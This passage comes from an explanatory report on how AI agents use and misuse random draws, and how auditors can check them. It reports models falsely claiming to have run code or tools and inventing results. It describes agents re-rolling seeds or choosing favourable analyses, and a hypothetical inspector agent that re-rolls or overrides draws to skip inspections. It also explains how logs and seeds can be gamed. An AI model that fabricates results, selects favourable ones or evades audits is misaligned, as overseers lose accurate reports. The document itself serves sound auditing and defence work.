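A model can also report a random result that no random source produced. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for a random number, and one of them, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its reasoning. This model had no tools, but in more than 60% of its replies it proposed calling Python's function for random integers, and in many of these it described running the function and getting a number. In about 60% of replies it imagined a physical process, such as rolling dice or drawing numbers from a hat. In about 30% it proposed a calculation from the date or time, which it often claimed to know although it had no clock.

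In one reply, the model invented seven coin flips and read them as the binary number 1001001, or 73. To convert this to a number from 1 to 100, its rule was to add 1 to anything up to 99 and subtract 28 from anything higher, which gave 74. This method would be biased even with real coins. It makes every number from 72 to 99 twice as likely as the others, because each can be reached in two ways (72, for example, is both 71 + 1 and 100 − 28), although the model asserted that each outcome had its own number.

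DeepSeek-R1 also discarded many of its invented numbers. For the range from 1 to 100, a single reply could contain about 40 candidates, many of them dropped without explanation. The model often decided that it was overcomplicating the task and picked a number outright, sometimes a familiar one such as 42 or 73. Its final answer often differed from the number it had apparently settled on. This resembles re-rolling, except that the model had no real draws to reject and the prompt gave it no reason to favor any number.

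Invented draws can be heavily biased even when a model has no motive to prefer one result. In Foster's task with stated probabilities, Gemma 4 often described imaginary draws but never chose the less likely letter. Nemotron used similar phrases in 82% of its replies, Gemini in 36% and Haiku in 8%, and these three models almost never chose the less likely letter.

Users may believe a model that falsely claims to have run code. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes real conversations in which a chatbot presented made-up output as the result of running a program. Some users noticed such fabrications and objected, but others did not.

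Giving a model a tool doesn't fully prevent invented results. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models on tasks that required tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. Depending on the model, 0% to 42.5% of runs ended with an answer that reported a tool's result although no tool had run. The software around the models was largely responsible, because when a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same message, the software accepted the answer and never ran the request. This happened in 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs in which no tool ran.

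With a random-number tool, the same fault would let a model request a draw, invent a result such as "the tool returned 0.42" and act on it. A developer can prevent this by making the host stop the model's output as soon as it requests a tool. Using the provider's built-in interface for tool calls also helps. Qwen2.5-14B, one of the models Gurram tested, called tools in 61% of runs with the original setup and 93.5% with a built-in interface.

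A tool may also run and return nothing useful. For *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) built 1,024 test cases in which the tool always fails. When the tool's reply included an explicit error status, the models never made up a value. When the reply had the status "ok" but the value was missing, corrupted or out of date, the models asserted one anyway in up to 45.3% of cases. Sethi and colleagues also examined nine software frameworks for building agents, and none included instructions for the model on what to do if a tool fails.

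A random-number tool should return a clear error when it has no number to give, so that the agent is less likely to invent one. This matters more for random numbers than for most other data. Someone can compare an invented temperature for Mumbai with a weather report, but an invented draw of 0.42 looks as plausible as any other. The host can catch it only by checking each action against the numbers the tool returned.

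### Research agents and the best of several runs

Research agents have a more obvious reason to prefer some results. Many simulations and machine-learning experiments depend on a seed, so running one again with a new seed is another draw. An agent that tries several seeds and reports only the best result is re-rolling. If a method's accuracy is normally distributed across seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of five runs will on average be about 1.2 points above the method's true mean, and the best of ten about 1.5 points above. That could easily make a new method look better than an old one that the agent ran only once.

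*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark for agents working on open scientific problems, checks whether the agent reported all its random seeds or only the favourable ones. People who run experiments on agents can also choose seeds for the results they give, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists tuning the seed to get a desired response among the choices that can bias a study.

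There is better evidence on a related form of selection, in which the agent tries several analyses of the same data. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analysis chosen in advance would give a significant result (a p-value of 0.05 or less) about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88% of the time. The highest rate among the four agents tested was 98%.

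By the formula for re-rolling, an agent with a 5% chance of success on each independent try would need about 15 tries for a 54% chance of at least one success, and about 41 for an 88% chance. These figures are the number of independent tries that would match the agents' results. They aren't estimates of how many analyses the agents ran, because analyses of the same data aren't independent.

Gunsilius and colleagues detect this kind of selection by running the agent again:

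1. They take the analysis that the agent reported and run its code on many random subsamples of the data.
2. They reset the agent and give it the subsamples, to see how often it chooses the same analysis again.
3. They divide the rate at which it does so on subsamples where the result looks at least as favourable as the original by its overall rate.

A ratio of 1 means the choice didn't depend on the result. If the ratio is 2, the agent is twice as likely to report the analysis when the result looks good, and by Bayes' rule a reported p-value of 0.03 should be 0.06. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, the ratio for GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly 2, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. An agent's account of its own restraint is weak evidence. On another dataset, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose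 its analysis again when the result was significant.

The prompt asked for a compelling finding, so the agents weren't acting purely on their own preferences. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) show in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* how easily a prompt can supply a preference. They gave agents the same data and question but different personas, and the agents often reached opposite conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 human research teams had also analysed, the gap between agents with opposing personas was 72% as large as the gap between researchers with opposing ideologies.

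Agents don't always choose the flattering result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers read the raw model calls and all the code behind two papers that agents had written, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Two papers are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that selection depends a good deal on what the agent has been asked to produce.

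### Draws that cost something to obey

None of these studies directly tests whether an agent will obey a draw that goes against its interests. Yang's models never agreed to follow the suggestions, the die rolls mattered only to the user, and the research agents chose among analyses. Foster's game comes closest because it offers one player a large prize. But the models didn't have to state a mapping rule, and in equilibrium they would lose nothing by obeying.

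The inspector who commits to a 10% inspection rate would make a better test, since each inspection finds nothing and leaves the inspector worse off. The agent would state its mapping rule, draw through a tool that records every number, and remain free to draw again or override the result. The researcher would then compare how often the agent disobeys "inspect" with how often it disobeys "skip". If it disobeys only because it sometimes misapplies the rule, the two rates should be similar. A much higher rate for "inspect" would suggest that the agent prefers to skip.

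Such a test needs many decisions, because the agent rarely draws the costly option, "inspect". In 1,000 decisions, it would come up about 100 times. If the agent obeyed every time, the researcher could be 95% confident only that it skips fewer than about 3% of its inspections. Skipping 3% would lower a planned inspection rate of 10% to 9.7%, which is just low enough to make violations worthwhile for the other side. A developer could keep the real rate above 10% by planning to inspect 10.5% of the time.

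## What a log of draws can show

A researcher who ran that test would see every draw the agent made, but someone auditing a working agent has only the records its host kept. If these contain only actions, the auditor has to look for a suspicious pattern over many decisions. With a log that also includes the draws, the auditor can detect a single re-roll.

### What to record

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim about an agent is checkable only if it specifies the policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent inspects at random" specifies none of these. An auditor could more easily check "in each of the 744 hours of March, the agent inspected with probability 0.10 and obeyed its first draw, according to the host's log and the servers' access records". The auditor and the operator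 should agree on the wording before either looks at the log, so that neither can choose an interpretation to fit it.

For each decision, a useful log contains:

- an identifier, which the host assigns
- the probabilities and the mapping rule, which the agent or the host writes down before the draw
- every draw the agent requested, in order, and any request that failed
- the action that the host carried out
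- the time of each entry and its place in the sequence.

The log has sequence numbers because the clocks on two machines can differ by more than the second or two between a rule and a draw.

Here is part of an invented log for an agent that should inspect with probability 0.10:

| Decision | Rule | Draws | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 09:00:00, inspect if below 0.10 | 09:00:02, 0.6213 | 09:00:05, skip |
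| 102 | 10:00:00, inspect if below 0.10 | 10:00:02, 0.0457; 10:00:06, 0.7310 | 10:00:09, skip |
| 103 | 11:00:00, inspect if below 0.10 | 11:00:02, 0.0822 | 11:00:05, skip |
| 104 | 12:00:00, inspect if below 0.10 | none | 12:00:04, skip |
| 105 | 13:00:06, inspect if 0.90 or more | 13:00:02, 0.0314 | 13:00:08, skip |

The agent skipped the inspection all five times. An honest agent would do that 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the actions alone are not suspicious. But the agent used the tool correctly only in decision 101. In 102, the first draw called for an inspection and the agent asked for another number, which is a re-roll. In 103, it drew once and overrode the result. In 104, it never called the tool.

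In decision 105, the rule gives an inspection the right probability and the action follows the rule. But the times in the log show that the agent wrote the rule four seconds after it got the number, so it could have picked a rule to suit the action it wanted. A tool like Wang's die, which requires the probabilities before it returns an option, prevents this.

An agent could also re-roll by abandoning a decision and opening a new one under another identifier. Each entry would look correct by itself, so the auditor should compare the identifiers with a list of the decisions that were due, such as one per hour, and ask about any draw without an action. Evidence of the action should come from the system the agent acted on. For example, if the agent reports that it inspected server A, server A's access record can confirm it.

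### Checking the actions alone

Suppose the log contains only actions. An agent should take some action with probability 0.10, but it is biased toward that action and redraws once if the first draw selects something else, which raises the actual probability to 0.19. The auditor counts how often the agent takes the action in n decisions and runs a standard two-sided test at the 5% level.

If the agent is honest, the share of decisions with this action has a standard deviation of √(0.10 × 0.90/n), or 0.300/√n. The auditor raises the alarm if the share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 0.10. If the real probability is 0.19, the standard deviation is √(0.19 × 0.81/n), or 0.392/√n. To catch the agent 80% of the time, the alarm threshold has to lie 0.84 of these standard deviations below 0.19. The smallest suitable n therefore satisfies

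0.10 + 1.96 × 0.300/√n = 0.19 − 0.84 × 0.392/√n,

which gives √n = (0.588 + 0.329)/0.09, or about 10.2, and n of about 104. In 104 decisions, an honest agent would take the action about 10 times, and the auditor would raise the alarm at 17. Even then, the auditor would know only that the rate was too high. The agent might have re-rolled, overridden its draws or planned for the wrong probability.

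An agent that uses its retry this way draws a second number in 90% of its decisions. If the log includes the draws, the auditor will probably find a second draw in the first decision.

The gap between the two methods widens as deviations get smaller. By the same formula, an auditor who sees only actions needs about 78,000 decisions to detect an inspector that skips 3% of its planned inspections. An auditor who also sees the draws will probably find an override within 1,000 decisions. A single override shows that the agent departed from the policy, though it could be an honest mistake.

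### Draws that an auditor can repeat

A number in a log might still be made up. Foster dealt with this by making every draw reproducible. The host computed each draw's seed from a master seed fixed for the whole run, the decision's identifier, and the draw's position within that decision. Foster's audit program then recomputed every draw. It also compared the stored replies with the providers' original responses and checked that each recorded action was the model's final reply.

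An ordinary pseudorandom generator is good enough for such an experiment. If the agent has opponents, its host should instead use a keyed hash. This function turns the master seed and a label such as "decision 102, draw 1" into a number that nobody can predict without the seed. An auditor who has the seed can recompute the number, and a made-up or altered entry won't match.

This scheme fails if the agent learns the master seed, and Foster never showed the models any seeds. An agent that knows the seed can compute the draw before it writes its rule, so the order of the entries no longer shows that it chose the rule without knowing the draw. If it can also choose the identifiers, it doesn't need to adjust the rule. An agent that wants an action with probability 0.10 can try ten identifiers and has a 65% chance of finding one whose draw selects that action. The log would still contain a rule,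 a single draw and the action that the draw selected, in the expected order.

An opponent with the seed could predict every inspection. Foster's master seeds ran from 2026101701 to 2026101708, which look like a date followed by a two-digit number. This is harmless in an experiment, but a year has only 36,500 such numbers, and an opponent who knew the format could test them all against a few known draws in seconds. A host in real use needs a long random seed, stored where the agent's tools can't read it. The host should also switch to a new seed before giving the old one to an auditor, who could otherwise use it to predict later draws.

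### Retries, replays and copies

Many developers run agents on durable-workflow systems, which save the result of each step so that a program can continue after a crash. Such a system typically replays the program, running the code again from the start but using the saved results instead of repeating the steps.

A replay that drew a new random number could take a different path from the original run. Temporal's *Side Effects* therefore tells developers to draw the number inside a function whose result the system saves and returns on replay. Its example of faulty code draws a whole number from 0 to 99 but stores it in an ordinary variable instead of returning it, so the variable is always 0 on replay. Under the rule "inspect if below 10", the replayed agent would always choose to inspect, whatever number it originally drew. LangChain, whose software many developers use to build agents, similarly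 advises them to wrap random draws in tasks so that a resumed run retrieves the earlier number.

A system can protect a draw only after saving it. Cadence's *Side effect* warns that its equivalent function may run more than once under certain failure conditions. This amounts to a re-roll if the failure depends on the number drawn. Suppose the host draws a server and inspects it in a single step, and inspections of server C fail half the time. According to AWS, its system keeps the result of a step the first time the step succeeds, so every failed inspection would lead to a new draw. If the host retries until an inspection succeeds, server C's share of completed inspections falls from 1/4 to 1/7, and the other three servers' shares rise to 2/7 each. An attacker who controlled server C could avoid inspection entirely by making every attempt fail. The host can prevent this by saving the draw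 in a separate step and retrying only the inspection.

Foster's experiment also included retries. The host replaced invalid final replies, but for Qwen3.8 it replaced only 318 of 13,278, too few to bias the results much.

Restarting a whole run can also change the numbers. Temporal gives each run an identifier and says it assigns a new one when it retries a workflow. The system's built-in random numbers depend on this identifier, according to *Workflow Determinism*, a post on the company's forum. A host that retries failed runs can therefore draw new numbers without anyone intending it. A replay keeps the old identifier, according to another forum post, *Replay a Workflow multiple times not working*.

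An operator can also reset a run by hand. Mistral AI's *Resetting Workflows* describes a system in which the operator picks a point in the run's history. The system then ends the current run, copies everything up to that point into a new run and continues from there. Resetting to a point after the draw keeps the old number, but resetting to a point before it produces a new one, so someone who disliked a draw could use a reset to get another. The system records a reason for each reset, and an auditor should read these reasons alongside the draws.

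| Event | Ordinary random draw | Draw derived from the decision identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Replay after the host saved the draw | Same number | Same number |
| Retry of the whole run | New number | Same number |
| Reset to a point before the draw | New number | Same number |
| Reset to a point after the draw | Same number | Same number |
| Agent copied before the draw | New number for each copy | Same number for all copies |
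| Agent copied after the draw | Same number for all copies | Same number for all copies |

The right-hand column assumes that the retry or copy keeps the decision's identifier. The host can choose which draws the copies share by changing what the identifier includes. If the copies have to spread out over the servers, the host should add each copy's number to the identifier, so that their draws after the copying are separate. If the copies have to match, like the courier and the colleague with two lockers, it should leave the number out. The log also needs to record which run each copy came from, or an auditor may count one shared draw as several independent ones.

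### Hash chains and public logs

Even a complete log is poor evidence if somebody can edit it afterwards. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same value. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, each row of the log stores a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash, which is computed from the row's contents, the sequence number and the previous hash. If someone deletes the second draw from decision 102, the next row still stores the deleted row's hash, which doesn't match the hash of the row now before it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a short program that recomputes such a chain from the first entry and reports the first mismatch.

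Some workflow systems now offer similar protection. Dapr (2026) added optional tamper detection for workflow histories in June. According to Dapr's *Workflow history signing*, the software signs every event in a run's history and checks the chain of signatures whenever it loads the run.

A person with full control of an unsigned log can change an entry and recompute every later hash, so the hash chain won't reveal the change. Removing entries from the end is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genome design, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a truncated log looks complete. The remedy is to regularly give the latest hash and the number of entries to someone outside the operator's control.

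The operator can also publish them in an append-only log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cites Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. These logs hash their entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, an operator can prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one by supplying about 20 hashes. But people who rely on such a log have to compare the final values they receive, since a dishonest operator could show them different versions of the log. If the organisation that runs the agent also runs the log, outsiders still have to trust it.

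### Events that nobody logged

None of these methods can detect an event that the host never wrote down. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, lists completeness among the properties the log isn't meant to guarantee. Zhao proves that this limit applies to any check that reads only the audited party's own records. Suppose the host draws 0.0457 for decision 102, discards it, draws 0.7310 and logs only the second number. Its log is identical to that of an honest host whose first draw was 0.7310. A check that reads only this log must give the same result in both cases, so it is either wrong in one of them or inconclusive. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because both logs verify.

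Refuting a claim therefore takes less evidence than supporting it. One authenticated override refutes the claim about March, but to support it, the auditor needs evidence that the log covers all 744 decisions and every draw made for them.

Derived seeds close part of this gap. An auditor who recomputes draw 1 of decision 102 gets 0.0457, not the logged 0.7310. This check works only if the host could not change the master seed after seeing the draws, which a commitment to the seed can establish.

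In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an outsider can learn from the logs that hosts actually keep. They examined 16 software frameworks for agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. They also added a hash chain to one host's log and made the host falsify its own records as it ran. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the host left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model never wrote.

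Logs can be incomplete without any bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used host for programming agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model requests several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks again, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent dropped replies for this reason or because a request had an invalid input. An auditor who finds no call to a random-number tool in such a log could wrongly conclude that the model never asked for a draw.

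Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal tampering. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked models and people whether anyone had tampered with them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. A majority of three people flagged 37% of the altered records.

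A second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues ran a separate program that logged everything passing between the host and the model, as well as the processes the host started. They compared this log with the host's own record. An item that appears only in the outside log is an omission by the host, and one that appears only in the host's record is a fabrication. Using rules fixed before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

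The same arrangement suits a random-number tool. A separate team can run the service that makes the draws and keep its own log. A draw that appears only in the service's log may be a hidden re-roll. If a number is in the host's log but not the service's, it was made up. The comparison depends on the second log being kept honestly. Dai and colleagues could check theirs against copies of all 708 model calls that the model's provider had stored, and every copy matched.

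### Checking token sampling itself

An agent that relies on token sampling normally leaves no draws to audit. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a way to reconstruct them afterwards. Their main aim was to catch providers that serve a model incorrectly, for example in a compressed form that costs less to run, but their method also checks the sampling:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on the model, its settings and a seed.
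2. For each token, the provider uses the seed to generate a random amount for every candidate. It multiplies this by the temperature, adds it to the candidate's score and picks the candidate with the highest total. With the right kind of noise, this gives the same probabilities as laying the candidates along a line from 0 to 1.
3. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and generates the same random amounts. It can process the whole text at once, which is faster than writing it token by token.
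4. For each token, the verifier calculates how far the provider's choice falls short of the highest total. If the two agree, the gap is zero.

The customer-service model in Hydari and Iqbal's example gave its four tokens scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed produces 0.2, 1.6, −0.4 and 0.9. Adding these to the scores gives 2.7, 2.95, 0.6 and −0.1, so the provider should pick the second token, "escalate the case". If it reports "look up the order" instead, the gap between the two totals is 0.25.

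Honest providers sometimes show gaps too, because different hardware rounds the scores differently. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The verifier therefore caps extreme values, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with those from trusted runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens per configuration. In most settings, it reliably detected a wrong seed or heavy compression of the model within 100 to 500 tokens, while subtler compression took 1,000 to 5,000. The shared seed also makes cheating harder. When the researchers adjusted a compressed model's temperature to hide the difference, DiFR still detected it, but a simpler test that only checks whether the tokens are about as likely as they should be did not.

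The method was less reliable for the largest model when the trusted runs came from several types of hardware. The standard version then missed a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 and a fault that, 1% of the time, made the software choose between the top two tokens with equal probability. Matching the provider's hardware or giving more weight to rare large gaps restored good results.

To use DiFR, the verifier needs the model's weights, so customers can't check closed models such as Claude or GPT, although the companies that own them can. The verifier also needs the seed and the provider's exact sampling procedure. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a companion paper, reports that when filtering leaves only one candidate token, some software picks it without using a random number. If the verifier's software uses one anyway, its random-number generator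 is out of step with the provider's from then on. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one propose several tokens in advance.

A random choice of action is also hard to check because it may depend on a single token. Karvonen and colleagues note that when the verifier pools thousands of tokens, a passing result supports the batch as a whole but not each answer in it. If a provider changed only the token naming the server, the average would barely change. The auditor could examine the gap for that token alone, but if two servers were nearly tied, rounding could explain the difference.

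*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) avoids this uncertainty by making the computation exactly repeatable. The customer signs a request that fixes the software, the type of graphics processor, the sampling settings and the seed. The provider publishes an encrypted copy of the request and the answer, along with a signed receipt. For a limited time, anyone can demand a re-run, and the provider loses a deposit if the answer differs by one byte. This can expose a single altered token, but everyone has to use the same type of processor and the same software versions. Replaying a tool's draw, by contrast, takes one small calculation on any computer.

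Both methods check only that the provider sampled correctly from the model's probabilities, not whether those probabilities were right. A model that inspects server C 70% of the time instead of 25% would pass. An agent's operator could also pass after running the same request with several seeds and keeping the answer it preferred, unless someone else had fixed the seed in advance.

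## Commit-then-reveal protocols for draws nobody can rig

An auditor can recompute a draw from its seed, but the check proves little if the operator tried a thousand seeds and kept the one with the draws it liked best. To rule that out, someone has to fix the seed, or at least part of it, before anyone knows which draws it will produce. Cryptographers have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly for people who don't trust each other and have no referee.

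Suppose a contract says that a buyer's agent will audit each month's invoices from a supplier with probability 0.3. The operator of the random-number tool could rig the draw by inventing a number, or by drawing several and returning the one it prefers. The agent, or the buyer who owns it, could re-roll, override the draw, or choose which numbers trigger an audit after seeing the result. The supplier, an outside party to the decision, would like to predict the draw or push it towards "no audit". One company often fills two of these roles, as the buyer does here by running both the agent and the tool.

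### Hiding and binding

To make a commitment, the operator publishes a value that fixes a secret without showing it, and later opens the commitment by revealing the secret. A commitment is binding if nobody can open it to a different secret, and hiding if nobody can work out the secret before the operator opens it.

The simplest commitment is a hash of the secret. It is binding because nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. But it doesn't hide a secret that has only a few possible values. If the operator publishes the hash of the digit 7, the supplier can hash all ten digits and see which one matches. The operator therefore adds a nonce, a long random number used only once, and publishes the hash of the digit and the nonce together. With a 32-byte nonce, the supplier would have to search through 2²⁵⁶ possibilities for each digit. The operator reveals the nonce along with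 the digit so others can recompute the hash.

Choi, Manoj and Bonneau (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of public sources of randomness, that a long random secret needs no nonce. A mapping rule that has to stay secret does need one, because an opponent can guess the few plausible rules and hash each one.

### A draw made from two numbers

The buyer and the supplier first agree on an identifier for the decision, such as "invoices, November 2026", and on the rule "A if below 0.3", where A means an audit. They then make the draw together:

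1. The operator picks a random digit, here 7, and a nonce. It publishes the hash of the identifier, the rule, the digit and the nonce.
2. The supplier picks a random digit, here 5. It signs a message containing this digit and the operator's hash, and sends it.
3. The operator reveals the 7 and the nonce.
4. Both sides add the digits and keep the remainder after dividing by 10. The sum is 12, so the remainder is 2.
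5. They divide the remainder by 10 to get a draw of 0.2. This is below 0.3, so the agent audits the invoices.

Whatever digit the operator picked, the supplier's ten possible digits lead to ten different remainders. If the supplier picks at random, all ten remainders are therefore equally likely. The same is true if only the operator picks at random, so one honest side is enough, provided that neither digit depends on the other. The commitment ensures this, because the operator fixed its 7 before it saw the 5, and the supplier chose its 5 without seeing the 7. If the operator had announced its digit openly, the supplier could have replied with 8, making the draw 0.5 and avoiding an audit.

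Three of the ten possible draws (0.0, 0.1 and 0.2) are below 0.3, so the probability of an audit is exactly 0.3. Single digits can't produce a probability of 0.25 or 1/3. Real protocols use far larger numbers, which can match any probability almost exactly.

Anyone with the messages can then check the result:

| Check | In the example | Cheating it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The supplier's signed message contains the operator's hash | The operator chose its digit after seeing the 5 |
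| Opening | The identifier, rule, 7 and nonce give the published hash | The operator swapped its digit or the rule |
| Signature | The supplier's signature on the 5 is valid | The operator altered the supplier's digit |
| Uniqueness | Nobody registered another commitment for the November invoices | The operator ran the protocol several times and kept one result |
| Arithmetic | 7 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2, so the draw is 0.2 | The operator reported a false draw |
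| Rule | 0.2 is below 0.3, so the action is A | The agent applied a different rule |
| Action | The accounting system has a record of the audit | The agent overrode the draw |

These checks protect the buyer and the supplier from each other, but the two companies could still deceive a tax inspector by making up the whole exchange afterwards. An outsider needs a third party's evidence of when the exchange took place, or a number that neither company supplied.

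If several participants commit at once, one of them can also copy another's commitment, wait for its owner to reveal, and then reveal the same digit and nonce. In a two-person version of the sum, the remainder would then always be even, and the probability of a draw below 0.3 would rise to 0.4. Including each participant's name in the hashed data prevents this, because a copied commitment opens to the wrong name.

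### Quitting after seeing the result

Once the supplier has sent its 5, the operator knows the result and the supplier doesn't. An operator that dislikes the result can claim that its computer crashed, and Choi and colleagues note that nobody else can tell a false claim from an honest failure. If the two sides then restart once, an operator that wants an audit raises its chance from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, while one that wants to avoid an audit cuts the chance to 0.3² = 0.09.

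The two sides could agree on a default result for when someone fails to reveal. That works in the setting of Manuel Blum's *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981), in which a divorced couple in different cities want to decide who gets the car. If anyone who hangs up loses the car, hanging up never helps. But choosing such a default requires knowing which result each side wants. A buyer might want an audit because it is in a dispute with the supplier, or want to avoid one because audits are expensive. If the default is an audit, a buyer that wants one can get it every month by revealing its digit when the draw calls for an audit and going silent when it doesn't.

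Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties can't remove all bias from a coin flip by exchanging messages if an honest party must always get a result, even when the other quits. In any such protocol with r rounds, one party can bias the coin by an amount at least proportional to 1/r. Neither side knows anything about the result at the start and both know it at the end, so one side must learn something before the other does, and it can then quit if it dislikes what it has learned. More rounds can shrink this advantage but can't eliminate it. Moran, Naor and Segev later found a two-party protocol whose bias shrinks in proportion to 1/r, as *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* recounts. With their protocol, cutting the bias to a tenth takes about ten times as many rounds.

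### Penalties, recovery and delay

In the conference talk *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, Bonneau (2025) describes the designs that followed as essentially patches for this attack. The most direct one is a deposit that a participant loses if it doesn't reveal. Suppose the draw calls for an audit that would cost the buyer $5,000. Forcing a restart gives the buyer a 70% chance of avoiding the audit, which is worth $3,500 on average, so the deposit has to be larger than that.

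Setting the deposit requires knowing what each result is worth to anyone who might withhold. This is feasible for a lottery with a known prize, but much harder for a public source of random numbers that strangers use for their own purposes. Honest participants also lose their deposits if their connection fails, and an attacker may be able to cause such failures. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum has used a scheme of this kind, called RANDAO, since 2020. A participant that withholds its contribution gives up the reward for adding a block of transactions, but according to Bonneau, withholding can still be profitable.

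Larger groups can recover a number that a participant fails to reveal. Each participant splits its number into encrypted pieces and gives one to every other participant, so that a large enough subset can rebuild it. Choi and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the size of that subset. A smaller subset tolerates more failures, but fewer participants then have to collude to learn the result early. Two parties can't use this method, because a supplier that could rebuild the buyer's digit by itself would do so before choosing its own digit.

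A delay function has a set number of steps that must run one after another, so adding more computers doesn't make it faster. In a design called Unicorn, participants publish their numbers before a deadline, without committing to them first. Someone then combines the numbers, runs the delay function on them and publishes the output as the draw. Suppose the buyer and the supplier have one minute to submit and the function takes an hour. The supplier may see the buyer's number first, but it would need an hour to find out what draw a particular reply would produce, or six minutes with hardware ten times as fast. Participants also have nothing left to withhold once the numbers are public, because anyone can compute the result from them.

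Delay functions get around Cleve's theorem, which assumes that a cheater has time for any feasible computation before its next message is due. Bonneau and three co-authors proved in 2025 that a protocol needs some kind of delay function to stay fair when most participants cheat. *Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions* (Ball, Christ and colleagues, 2026) then closed the gap between the assumptions known to be necessary for such protocols and those known to be enough. The cryptocurrency Chia has used a delay function since 2021, of a type that produces a short proof so that others can check the output without repeating the slow computation. Someone still has to do that computation, and everyone has to wait for it, so an agent that must act within seconds can't use this method.

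### Randomness beacons

The buyer and the supplier can avoid most of these problems by taking their number from someone with no stake in the invoices. One option is a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes a new random value at fixed times.

drand is a beacon that several organisations run together. Its nodes (the computers that take part) jointly create a public key and a matching private key that exists only in pieces, one per node. In each round, every node uses its piece to produce a partial signature. Once enough of these are available, anyone can combine them into a full signature, and the hash of that signature is the round's random value. Only one valid signature exists for each round, whichever nodes contributed, so the nodes can't choose among several values. Anyone can check the signature with the public key.

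In March 2025, according to Bonneau, drand had 20 nodes at universities and companies, needed 11 of them for each signature, and published a value every 30 seconds. Ten nodes could stop the beacon by going offline. Eleven colluding nodes could compute every future value until the group replaced its keys. They couldn't change the values, but predicting them is enough to rig a draw if the colluders can also influence what people use the values for.

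NIST, the US standards agency, runs a beacon on its own. This is simpler, but users have to trust the agency. Choi and colleagues explain how a dishonest operator could cheat without leaving any statistical trace. It could encrypt 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key and publish the results. These would look random to everyone else, but the operator could predict them years ahead. There is no evidence that NIST does this, but no test of the published numbers could rule it out.

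### Verifiable random functions

A beacon publishes on its own schedule, so a developer who wants a separate number for each request can use a verifiable random function instead. The service running it has a secret key and a public key. For any input, it uses the secret key to compute an output and a proof, and anyone can check the proof with the public key. Each input has only one valid output, so the service can't pick a different one. An auditor can check one draw without learning the secret key, which would reveal all the other draws. If a host derives its seeds with a keyed hash instead, the auditor needs the key to check any draw.

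The service can still compute outputs privately in advance. If it can choose its key or the input, it can try many and use the one with the best result. It therefore has to register its public key first, and the input has to include something it can't choose. Gorman, Hanzlik and colleagues, in *VRaaS*, describe how Chainlink, a commercial service for programs that run on blockchains, does this:

1. The customer's program posts a request on the blockchain, a public ledger, and Chainlink's program gives it a unique number.
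2. The service waits until the ledger has confirmed the request.
3. It computes the function on the details of the request, including its number, and the hash of the block that contains it. Nobody knew this hash when the customer made the request.
4. It posts the output and the proof. A program on the blockchain checks the proof before passing the output to the customer.

Chainlink answered 10.5 million requests for random numbers in 2022. Supra, a similar service, divides the key among a committee. Gorman and colleagues prove that both follow a secure general design. They also prove that a service needs a public record of both the request and the answer, unless it can reliably identify its customers. Without a record of requests, a customer who wants heads can send two requests that nobody can link and keep the better answer, which raises the chance of heads from 1/2 to 3/4. A customer can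 also deny having received a bad answer if the answers aren't recorded.

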